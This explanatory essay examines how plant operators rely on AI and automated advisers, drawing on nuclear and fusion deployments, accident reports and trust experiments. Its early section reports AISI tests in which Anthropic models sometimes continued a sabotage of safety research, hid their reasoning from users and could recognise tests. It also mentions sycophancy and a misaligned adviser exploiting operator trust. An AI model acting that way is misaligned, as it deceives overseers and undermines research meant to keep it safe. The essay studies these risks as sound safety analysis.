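AI models do mislead people without their developers intending it. Nobody told the models in the RLHF experiment to mislead anyone, but they did, and GPT-4o agreed with its users' mistakes although OpenAI had not set out to make it do so. It is harder to say how often current models work against the people they are helping.

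*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of four of Anthropic's models in 297 scenarios. The models were Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which had not yet been released, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They acted as research agents inside an AI company, carrying out whole tasks without human help. Some of the research would have threatened the model's own continued operation. AISI found no case in which any of the models sabotaged the research unprompted.

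A second test began partway through a task, with a history in which an attempt at sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. In cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match what it presented to the user 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

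Another model had written the beginning of the sabotage, so these percentages do not measure how often a model starts deceiving spontaneously. The same situation could arise in a plant where one AI system takes over a task from another, or continues from a shift log that contains its predecessor's plans. AISI considers it unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

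The absence of unprompted sabotage is only partly reassuring. If the 297 scenarios were a random sample of a model's ordinary work, finding no sabotage would put the 95 percent upper bound on its rate at about 1 percent. That would still fall short of the 99.9 percent alignment probability needed for a change that risks 1,000 to gain 1. The scenarios are also not a random sample, because AISI wrote them to cover only safety research, which has little in common with advising an operator on a reactor's temperature.

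All four models could also reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. AISI therefore cannot rule out that they behaved better because they recognised the tests, although this result does not show that they did. The models' ability to recognise tests also makes hidden tests a less reliable way to catch a misaligned adviser. An adviser might, for example, recognise a simulated reactor fault by its unusually clean sensor data.

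A plant could better estimate how often its adviser is wrong by replaying its own records to it, with the original noise and gaps, and including past decisions whose results became known through later inspections. Engineers could then count the errors and check whether they favoured one goal, such as this week's output. The test can only use decisions with known results, so engineers would still learn little about the adviser's accuracy on decisions that no inspection ever settled.

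## Deployed systems and accident reports

Some operators already work with AI advisers in real plants, and the companies involved have published figures on speed, warning time and energy savings. Judging reliance also requires knowing how often operators accepted or overrode the advice, and whether anyone later checked the advice they rejected. This information is missing for all the deployments described here. Accident investigators reconstruct what people relied on, sometimes second by second, but the accidents discussed below involved older kinds of automation.

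### Nuclear plants

Most of the 94 nuclear reactors in the United States have accepted an offer of AI tools this year, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The tools are mainly language models that help staff search and prepare documents. Nuclear plants record how they deal with every potential problem, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, and staff can ask the software how someone solved a similar problem before. IEEE Spectrum stresses that the two products it describes, NIVA and Nuclearn's, work under human supervision and are kept well away from plant operations.

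NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, became available to the whole fleet in August. Atomic Canyon (2026), the Californian company that developed it with industry bodies, says that plants had tried two of its functions over six months. One answers questions in plain language and cites the records behind each answer. The other searches reports of past events by meaning, so it can find reports that do not contain the user's keywords. An engineer can use the citations to check a statement against its source, but they cannot reveal relevant reports that the search missed, so they protect against commission errors better than against omission errors. Atomic Canyon also says that users have begun to see benefits, but it gives no figures.

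AI tools that work with documents are already starting to support operations. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later this year. In July, Nuclearn launched software that combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to diagnose equipment faults and help staff manage alarms (Nuclearn, 2026). This software is an AI adviser if engineers act on its diagnoses, even though it may be unable to move a valve.

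Nuclearn says that several nuclear plants use the product and that it has significantly improved alarm response and diagnosis times. The company gives no numbers, and the AutoCAMS experiments showed that faster diagnoses are not necessarily better.

Other tools are even closer to operating decisions. ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave AI Labs developed with the plant operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear, forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its temperature-related limits. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave the tool an innovation award. Engineers can compare such a forecast with the values the plant later records, unless they changed the operating plan because of the forecast.

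Argonne National Laboratory has developed PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults for operators. The laboratory plans to offer it to both new and old plants, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* In a separate exercise, regulators, plant owners and technologists assessed a representative AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They expected it to help plants notice deviations early but saw a problem in explaining its outputs, according to American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. The exercise considered only a possible use, so it provides no evidence of how operators would respond.

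### Whether paperwork is safety work

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that using AI is risky even when it only prepares documents, because preparing them helps engineers make a nuclear plant safe. To get a licence, a company must show that it understands the plant's hazards and controls them. In Britain it does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, then compare designs that might prevent it, and the document records this reasoning. If an AI produces the document, the company may have it without having done the reasoning.

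Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that human review would make up for this. A language model can write convincing text that appears to comply with the rules but omits a hazard or misinterprets a dose limit. Automation bias may lead even expert reviewers to miss the error. They expect that a review thorough enough to overcome that bias would take longer than writing the document without AI.

Their evidence for that last claim is weak. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, but it used tools from early 2025 and did not involve safety cases. They also compare models' scores of below 50 percent on factual questions with the 95 to 99 percent reliability they say nuclear systems need. Those models are now old, and accuracy on such questions is not comparable with the reliability of a safety system.

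In a more useful review, which Guerra and Khlaaf also cite, two NASA researchers looked for studies of language models that write or assess safety arguments. They found none that compared the costs of different methods or measured how automation affects the people who supervise the work. They warn that automation changes what people do in the process and might leave them with tasks they are likely to fail at. So there is no direct evidence either that AI drafts make safety cases worse or that expert review keeps them as good.

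The industry answers that experts remain responsible and can put the time they save to better use. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, estimates in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI may get a user 70 to 90 percent of the way, after which the expert has to examine the result. He says that spending less time on drafting leaves more for developing and testing safety measures. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, says in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that AI should help workers do more and never replace them. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* describes good practice as having AI flag and summarise while qualified staff decide.

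FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that in a US Department of Energy test, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. This usually takes a team four to six weeks. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which worked with the department on the test, said that the commission's experts always validate what AI produces. The one-day figure does not measure how many errors the application contained.

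The two sides may also be talking about different work. In this test, the team started from an existing safety analysis. If engineers had already reasoned through the hazards, they would lose little by letting software put the results in the required format. They would lose much more if the software also wrote the analysis. TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, told reporters that the company, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, instead has AI check its plans and designs. This adds a check, as long as people do not check less themselves because of it.

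When AI writes the safety argument, the dispute is about how well people review it. Suppose engineers write a safety case with ten errors and reviewers find eight. An AI draft might also contain ten errors, but if these are harder to see and reviewers find only six, four remain instead of two. The AI would have to make half as many errors as the engineers for the final document to be equally sound. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made a model's wrong answers more convincing, which gives some reason to worry that errors in AI drafts will be harder to see. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same flawed plant design, having one write the safety case and the other revise an AI draft, and counting how many flaws each team finds.

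Khlaaf sees the Energy Department's plans as a move away from human control altogether. She told 404 Media that combining AI-written safety analysis with the aim of less than 5 percent human intervention in normal operation would be unheard of in other safety-critical fields. Guerra supports nuclear power and says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that it is safe because people spend a long time on licensing and learning from what goes wrong. A tool that finds reports of earlier failures could support that learning, as long as engineers read the reports.

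### Warnings before an alarm

AI advice has reached the control rooms of process plants such as refineries. In April 2026 Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, released an assistant that combines live readings with a site's past data to warn operators of trouble before an alarm goes off. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm normally would have, which gave operators time to act.

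Advance warning could be valuable, because people without AI reacted slowly to the tank failures in the formaldehyde experiment. But the average warning time is a vendor's figure and covers only the incidents that the assistant predicted. It excludes alarms the assistant missed and warnings of incidents that would not have happened anyway.

A made-up example shows how much those omissions can matter. Suppose an incident is developing in 10 out of 1,000 periods. The assistant warns of nine of them, but also gives false warnings in 5 percent of the 990 quiet periods, or about 50. Only about 15 percent of its warnings are then correct. The average warning time could still be ten minutes, but operators who had learned that most warnings were false might ignore the nine correct ones.

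False warnings are hard to count once operators act on them, because if no alarm follows, the operators' action may have prevented it. For the same reason, no one can tell the DIII-D controller's correct forecasts from its false alarms. A plant could get a better count by hiding the assistant's warnings from operators for a few months and comparing those warnings with the alarms that occurred. This would not show whether operators accept the right warnings, since they would not have seen any.

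### Fusion control rooms

Tokamaks run in separate pulses, called shots, and staff decide between shots what to change. In *Emulating Operator Expertise with Neural Networks for Tokamak Stability Control*, Speidell, Mordijck and colleagues propose an AI that would advise staff as they make these decisions. One part estimates the plasma's shape from measurements such as current and density. Another calculates the control settings needed to reach the shape the operator wants. They say it would be most useful early in a machine's life, when small changes often end the plasma and stability depends on the operator's skill in reading the instruments.

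The team trained the system on experimental and simulated data from MAST, a British tokamak, and tested it on unseen experimental data. Such a test can show how accurate the predictions are, but not whether operators would accept the suggestions or whether a suggested adjustment would have worked better than the one they made. Researchers could find that out by trying the suggestions on later shots.

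In the lecture *Tokamak Operations*, Rimini (2026), head of tokamak operations at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, sees a place for language models that read machine logs, identify recurring faults and track what fixed them. She says staff would first have to learn to write meaningful log comments instead of just "ok". She advises staying sceptical about AI for safety-critical functions and magnet protection, and stresses that models need validation, explanations and estimates of their own uncertainty.

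Software that works on one machine may not work on another. Tokamak operators use software to predict disruptions, which are losses of control over the plasma that happen within milliseconds and can damage the vessel. Rimini reports that a method from JET, a large British tokamak, worked on another tokamak, DIII-D, but a method from a German machine did not work on JET. Nobody has yet shown that AI can predict disruptions on a completely new machine. The operators of a new machine would therefore have little reason to trust a predictor when they had the least experience of their own.

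They may also have fewer instruments to check advice against. In a fusion power plant, Rimini explains, magnetic sensors will have to sit behind a thick layer of material that breeds fuel, so their readings will be noisier, later and less detailed. Kim, Bortolon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Advances Toward Intelligent Tokamak Operation*, describe AI systems that fill such gaps with virtual diagnostics, or estimates of what a missing or degraded instrument would show. These could keep a controller running when a sensor fails. But an operator who checks an adviser against a virtual reading may be comparing one model's output with another's, and the two could share an error if they use the same remaining sensors.

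### What the logs would have to contain

Google's data-centre cooling software used to recommend settings to operators and now controls the cooling directly. It can change settings 288 times a day. If a person spent two minutes approving each change, the work would take more than nine and a half hours a day. Google's 2018 account of the move to direct control reports the energy saved, but not how many recommendations operators had rejected or whether they were right to reject them. People outside the company therefore cannot tell whether the operators' review was a useful check or a formality.

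Suppose a plant did keep such records, and that its adviser made 1,000 recommendations with these results.

| | Operators accepted | Operators rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 900 | 50 |
| Advice was wrong | 20 | 30 |

The adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5 percent are wrong. Operators follow 40 percent of the wrong ones and reject about 5 percent of the right ones. If the plant investigates only the 920 accepted recommendations, because only those had any effect, it finds 20 errors and puts the error rate at 2.2 percent. It would find 30 errors and put the rate at 37.5 percent if it investigated only the 80 that operators disputed.

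To get the right figures, engineers would have to check a random sample from each column and weight the results by how often operators accept and reject advice. Rejected advice is harder to check because it was never carried out. Engineers can sometimes find out whether it was right by running a simulation or inspecting the equipment, such as opening up a pump that the adviser flagged as faulty. If the advice was a catalyst temperature that nobody tried, they may only be able to estimate what would have happened.

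### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

None of the aids in the following three accidents was an AI, but the accidents are still informative about advice because people had to decide how much to trust a machine and investigators could later establish what was true.

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report traces the error to the GPS antenna cable, which had come loose soon after departure, about 34 hours before the grounding. Without a signal, the receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading alone. This method, called dead reckoning, does not account for drift from wind and current. The receiver gave a brief alarm and showed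 small letters on its display to indicate the change, but the officers did not notice.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, using the same GPS receiver as the autopilot. The error grew to 17 miles over 34 hours, or about half a mile an hour, so no hourly position would have looked odd beside the one before. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and would have raised an alarm if the two had diverged. But the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, so the two agreed.

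A working Loran-C receiver on the bridge independently calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land, but the officers did not compare it with the GPS. If the drift was steady, the two positions would have differed by about ten miles after 20 hours. Under the checking rule, the comparison was worth making even if the chance that the GPS was wrong was tiny, because it took moments, was almost certain to reveal an error this large, and could save the ship.

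On the last evening, the officers interpreted other evidence to fit the position they believed was correct. One identified a radar echo as the buoy he was expecting, although it was a different buoy many miles away. Another did not see the next buoy but told the captain he had. The Board named this over-reliance among the probable causes, along with poor training and design faults in the bridge system.

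### The damage estimate for Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, engineers had estimated the damage during the flight using a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will cut into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the metal beneath to the heat of re-entry.

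The engineers discounted Crater's result for two reasons. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper cuts than occurred, and it did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile that might stop the debris. But the foam was hundreds of times larger than any projectile in those tests, so the earlier overestimates were no evidence that Crater would overestimate the damage from this impact.

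Judging by the outcome, the engineers under-relied on Crater, because they set aside its warning that the wing was in danger. The warning was right only in a broad sense, since Crater dealt with tiles and the fatal hole was in a panel on the wing's leading edge. The engineers also had good reason to doubt the model, which was being used far outside the range in which anyone had tested it. But they mistakenly treated that doubt as a reason for reassurance, when it should have left them uncertain about the damage.

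NASA could have reduced the uncertainty by asking the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers sought such pictures, but managers did not pursue the requests. In a later test for the Board, foam fired at a leading-edge panel made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The Board also concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, though very risky, might have been possible if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight. With seven lives at stake, the pictures would have been worth getting even if almost everyone expected them to show no damage.

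### The flight director on Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

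The aircraft's flight director works much like an adviser. It displays bars that show the pilot which way to steer, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. During the emergency the bars disappeared and came back several times, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA lists the bars among several possible reasons why the crew did not recognise the stall, because they may have made the pilot's wrong inputs seem right. Nobody can tell whether he was following the bars, so over-reliance on the flight director remains only a possible cause.

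The crew also failed to act on correct advice. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It had sounded briefly at the start, which may have made it seem like another false indication. Later it could mislead anyone who judged actions by their results. The system discarded sensor readings when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right action, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back.

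The written procedure for unreliable airspeed protected against part of this, but the crew did not apply it. It required pilots to turn off the flight director and, without relying on the speed reading, set a nose angle and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely. The altimeter also showed the aircraft falling fast. The pilots therefore had evidence against the flight director's bars, but they had to find it within seconds, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had a day and a half. The pilots also had to find it among many alarms, when some of the displays had recently been wrong.

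### What leaves no report

Accident reports describe in detail the few cases in which reliance on a machine ended in disaster, but they do not show how often operators follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Suppose that operators in some industry follow wrong advice 4,000 times a year and reject correct advice 10,000 times. If one in 1,000 errors of the first kind and one in 10,000 of the second lead to an accident, investigators will write four reports on over-reliance and one on under-reliance. A reader of the reports would conclude that over-reliance is four times as common as under-reliance, when it is less than half as common.

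Accident reports also leave out errors that someone caught in time. If an officer on the Royal Majesty had checked the Loran-C receiver, he would have corrected the course, and nobody outside the ship would have heard about it. The BEA partly filled this gap by examining more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising height. Those crews kept control, so the probe failure did not by itself make the crash inevitable. Nobody could have learned this from the accident alone.

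Harmless outcomes can also mislead. Foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80 percent of the shuttle missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and all of those shuttles had survived. Managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. But even with a danger that destroys a shuttle perhaps once in a hundred flights, they should have expected a long run of safe landings.

Errors that nobody discovers are the least likely to appear in records. The Royal Majesty followed a false position for 34 hours. If it had drifted into deep water, its officers might have found the loose cable in port and thought little of it. When bad advice makes a catalyst wear out a year early, operators may record it as a poor batch. Nuclear plants report problems as minor as a cracked sidewalk, but only if someone notices them.

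AI tools could make this gap smaller or larger. Software that searches thousands of fault reports may connect failures that no single engineer would have linked. But if the same software also helps to sort and summarise new reports, later searches may miss a fault that it wrongly treated as minor. And when an operator writes "ok" in the log beside an accepted recommendation, a reader cannot tell from that entry whether the operator checked it, what they would have done without it, or whether anyone ever found out if it was right.

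## Tests of ways to make reliance fit the advice

Even when operators cannot find out whether past advice was right, a plant can change how it presents the next recommendation. It can show the adviser's reasons, add a confidence figure, or make operators answer a question before they accept. It can also rearrange the work so that an undetected wrong recommendation does less damage. Researchers have tested displays and prompts on people, mostly in tasks with known answers. There is much less evidence on rearranging the work, and for the reactor some of the argument has to rely on arithmetic.

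### Showing what the automation is doing

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe call seeing into automation and seeing through it (*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, 2020). Operators see into a system when it shows them its goals, activities and limits. They see through it when it works so unobtrusively that they can ignore it, as drivers do with the electronic stability control that corrects a skid.

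Boeing treated the 737 MAX's MCAS software as something that could be invisible to pilots. Early designs included a light to warn them if MCAS failed, but Boeing later merged it with another system's failure indicator. Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the pilots in the two fatal crashes were fighting a system they could not see. Skraaning and colleagues take this as a warning against making automation invisible for convenience. They don't recommend showing everything, because in a 2009 simulator experiment, being able to see what the automation was doing overloaded nuclear operators and distracted them from their main work.

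The most ambitious plan for what automation should show its users is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, from US military research. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes its three levels. The first covers the automation's goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the model in 2020 and found that task performance had sometimes improved as predicted, but the effects on situation awareness were sparse and small. Designers had also put different information at the same level, so the tests did not all evaluate the same design.

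Later reviews are more favourable. A meta-analysis by Sargent and others, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. It also made them depend on the automation more. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. However, *Transparent Automated Advice* also mentions studies with no benefit and one in which people became too inclined to agree.

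The nuclear evidence is mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that transparency brought the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but a third experiment did not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures. An AI adviser that weighs a whole reactor's state and proposes a change is probably closer to the automation in the third experiment.

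A display also cannot reveal effects that the adviser's model leaves out. If the model omits catalyst ageing, its projection will show yield rising without problems, and the forecast will look complete to the operator. A display is more useful if it shows an assumption that the operator can check against other information, such as that the recommendation assumes 97 percent catalyst activity and that the catalyst was last sampled 11 weeks ago. An operator who knows about a bad batch of feed since then has a reason to refuse the recommendation.

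Skraaning and colleagues suggest giving operators a simplified rationale when an AI is too complex to explain fully, so that they can justify its decisions and build trust in it. I'm wary of this where outcomes stay hidden, because the simplified reasons may not be the ones that produced the advice, and operators would see no later results that could correct their trust.

### Stated confidence

An adviser can also show its confidence in its advice. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each person judged 40 cases, and the AI was right in 32 of them.

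| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and both scored above the AI's own 80 percent. The gain was about one or two cases in 40. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens the comparison.

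The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. People who saw confidence figures followed fewer of the low-confidence errors and more of the high-confidence errors than people who saw only predictions. The figures made people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, which helped when the two matched.

Other results conflict on whether stated confidence helps at all. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information did not improve that accuracy in a simulation in which novices managed uncrewed vehicles. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) report a significant gain in accuracy with confidence levels in a diabetes meal-planning task, but only 18 people used them.

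Behzad and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, so participants could learn how reliable a given confidence figure was. An operator choosing a catalyst temperature can't learn this in the same way. Testing an adviser's claim of 99 percent confidence would take about 300 verified recommendations without an error. The figure may also refer to the wrong outcome. An adviser could be justifiably 99 percent sure that raising the temperature by ten degrees will increase the yield within the hour, but have no idea how it will affect the catalyst.

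The same problem arises earlier with the accuracy figure for similar people. To produce that figure, the researchers trained a second model on thousands of past cases in which they knew whether the first model had been right. Engineers could train a similar model for feed rates, but they would have almost no such cases for temperatures.

### Questions and pauses

Another approach makes operators think before they accept the AI's advice. Chen and colleagues had 108 people answer 20 questions each, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six aids, such as questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect on its answer.

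The AI was wrong in 486 cases. People had begun with the right answer in 203 of these, and they abandoned it in 94 of those 203. The reflective questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.30), and their effect on engagement was borderline. Again the group had only 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The results give little support to the suggestion in the abstract that questions make people perform worse.

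In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people with high trust in an AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers to science questions when they had to wait ten seconds before deciding. Falsely telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not make them accept more right answers.

A ten-second pause may be long enough for someone to remember a science fact, but it won't tell an operator how fast a catalyst is ageing. In a control room, a pause can help operators use evidence they already have, and a specific question would probably do that better than a general request to reflect. In AutoCAMS, some students opened the reading that contradicted the aid but could not report it afterwards. Requiring them to type in the nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis would at least have made them read it, though none of these studies tested that. The plant's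 engineers should write such questions, because an adviser that chose them could steer attention away from its own errors.

### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to teach people when to distrust an AI by having them debug it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, though they did not know its accuracy. After ten reviews, three of the four groups were given eight more and looked for errors in the AI's advice and in the words it highlighted as its reasons. After each of these eight, they learned whether the advice was right. Everyone then judged another ten reviews.

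The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy, and reliance moved the wrong way.

| Groups that did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 64% | 61% |

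The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the overall changes in reliance were not. The same people were compared before and after the exercise, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Still, there was no sign of the intended improvement. People followed good advice less often and got no better at resisting bad advice. Participants already thought the AI was right in about 58 percent of cases, while copying all its answers would have scored 80 percent.

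One likely cause is the choice of examples. To show both the AI's strengths and its weaknesses, the researchers made its advice wrong in half of the eight debugging cases, compared with a fifth of the other cases. A participant who took the debugging cases as typical would conclude that the AI was no more accurate than guessing. The group that saw the wrong advice first had the largest drop in switching, from 39 to 29 percent, though the order of the examples made no significant difference overall.

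In AutoCAMS, by contrast, seeing a false diagnosis early made students check more and catch more errors. I think the results differ because the students could test a suspect diagnosis by opening a few readings, whereas someone who doubts a hotel review can act on that doubt only by rejecting the advice. Operators can't test temperature advice for the reactor this way either, so a training course built around the adviser's worst failures could leave them refusing good recommendations for years.

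### Advice that changes with the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted what each participant saw to that person's current trust in the AI, rather than giving everyone the same warning. Participants solved 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing written cases.

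Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their next decision well. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

The researchers then added an argument for the AI's answer whenever trust was 4 or below, and reasons it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. The supporting arguments reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13 to 31 percent, and the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10 to 23 percent. Showing either kind all the time helped less and sometimes did harm. The method also worked with a real language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reducing over-reliance at high trust from 56 to 42 percent and under-reliance at low trust from 65 to 44 percent.

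These are some of the best results for any remedy described here, but they depend on participants learning the right answer after each problem. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that this does not happen in most real settings. Without that feedback, participants' trust would have depended on other cues and might not have indicated when they were about to make a mistake.

The system also needs an estimate of how much the operator trusts it. Asking the operator after every recommendation would soon become a nuisance, so the researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction. None reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Four of the five depended on whether the AI's recent advice had been right, so a plant could not calculate them for temperature advice.

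Stated trust may be a poor trigger. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one that introduced AI errors and measured whether people then relied on the AI less. In that study, reliance fell, but by less than trust ratings did.

High trust is also appropriate when the adviser is reliable. The calibrated AI in these experiments was right 71 percent of the time, so even there most of the counter-arguments opposed correct advice. If an adviser were right 99 percent of the time, nearly all the counter-arguments shown when trust was high would oppose correct advice, and operators would learn to skip them.

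For the reactor, I would base the warning on the evidence for the recommendation, not on an estimate of the operator's trust. For example, the adviser could give reasons against its recommendation whenever nobody had verified a similar one in the past year. This would also give a misaligned adviser less information to exploit, since a system that tracks how much each operator trusts it could predict when a bad recommendation is most likely to be accepted.

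### Deciding first, and the machine as critic

Operators who commit to a temperature before they see the advice cannot anchor on it. In the flight-planning study, pilots who drew their own routes noticed risks that others overlooked, which gives some reason to expect better judgment from deciding first. But the experiments with doctors, hotel reviews and meal plans all made people decide first, and people still relied too much on the advice. In the meal-planning study, all 94 of the right answers that people abandoned were ones they had committed to before seeing the advice. Deciding first clearly isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, but it may still help, since none of these experiments compared it with seeing the advice from the start.

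A bigger change is to have the operator propose a plan, such as raising the temperature to 510 °C, and have the software list what might go wrong. The nearest evidence is the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which students did much better with a chatbot that corrected their mistaken ideas than with one that agreed with them. However, the experimenters had built that chatbot to correct errors they had planted, and no one can instruct software to correct errors that nobody knows about.

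A critic that can only object has one advantage when its motives are in doubt, which is that it cannot start a harmful change. It can still block a useful change or fail to object to a harmful one. An operator who sees no objection may take that as approval and skip their own check, which would be an omission error. The software could reduce this risk by listing what it had examined, for example "no objection on pressure drop or feed quality; catalyst ageing not assessed", instead of showing a blank screen.

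### A second model

Plant operators can also ask two advisers. Suppose each must say whether to raise the temperature or leave it, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 9.5 percent of cases, and when they agree they are wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time. If they share four-fifths of their errors, they disagree in only 2 percent of cases, but their agreed answers are wrong about 4 percent of the time, which is little better than one adviser alone.

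Comparing two advisers' answers is one of the few checks that yield information without any outcomes. When the advisers give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree in 10 percent of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 10 percent, so their average error rate is at least 5 percent. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the average error rate but no maximum, because the advisers can also agree on a wrong answer.

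The second model is more useful if it is built from different data. Another model trained on the same plant's records would have the same confounding between heat and catalyst wear, whereas one based on laboratory tests of catalyst ageing would have different faults.

### Three precautions for the hotter reactor

#### A simulated run

Before accepting advice to run the reactor ten degrees hotter, the operator could simulate the effect. Suppose the catalyst lasts 24 months at 500 °C, wears out only through sintering, and costs 240 units to replace, or 10 a month. The activation energies that Argyle and Bartholomew list lead to very different estimates of the monthly cost at 510 °C.

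| | 30 kJ/mol | 150 kJ/mol |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the rate of sintering at 510 °C | 6% | 35% |
| Catalyst life at 510 °C | 22.6 months | 17.8 months |
| Extra monthly profit needed to cover the wear | 0.6 | 3.5 |

If the hotter run earns an extra 5 a month, it is profitable across the whole range of activation energies, so the operator can accept the advice without knowing the true value. If it earns an extra 2, the decision depends on the activation energy, which nobody in the plant has measured. The simulation hasn't tested the advice in that case, but it does identify what to test, and a laboratory might be able to measure how fast this catalyst ages.

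A single simulated run at one assumed value would hide all this, and its result would look certain. The simulation also covers only the mechanisms its builders included, so it would not show the effects of a hot spot or a poisoned feed if they had left those out.

#### A small trial

The operator could instead run at 510 °C for a week and then return to the normal temperature. This would give a reasonable estimate of the effect on yield, particularly if the plant alternated hot and normal weeks several times. The trial would cause extra sintering, which can't be fully reversed. But even at the highest activation energy, a hot week uses up only about two and a half more days of catalyst life than a normal one, which most plants could accept.

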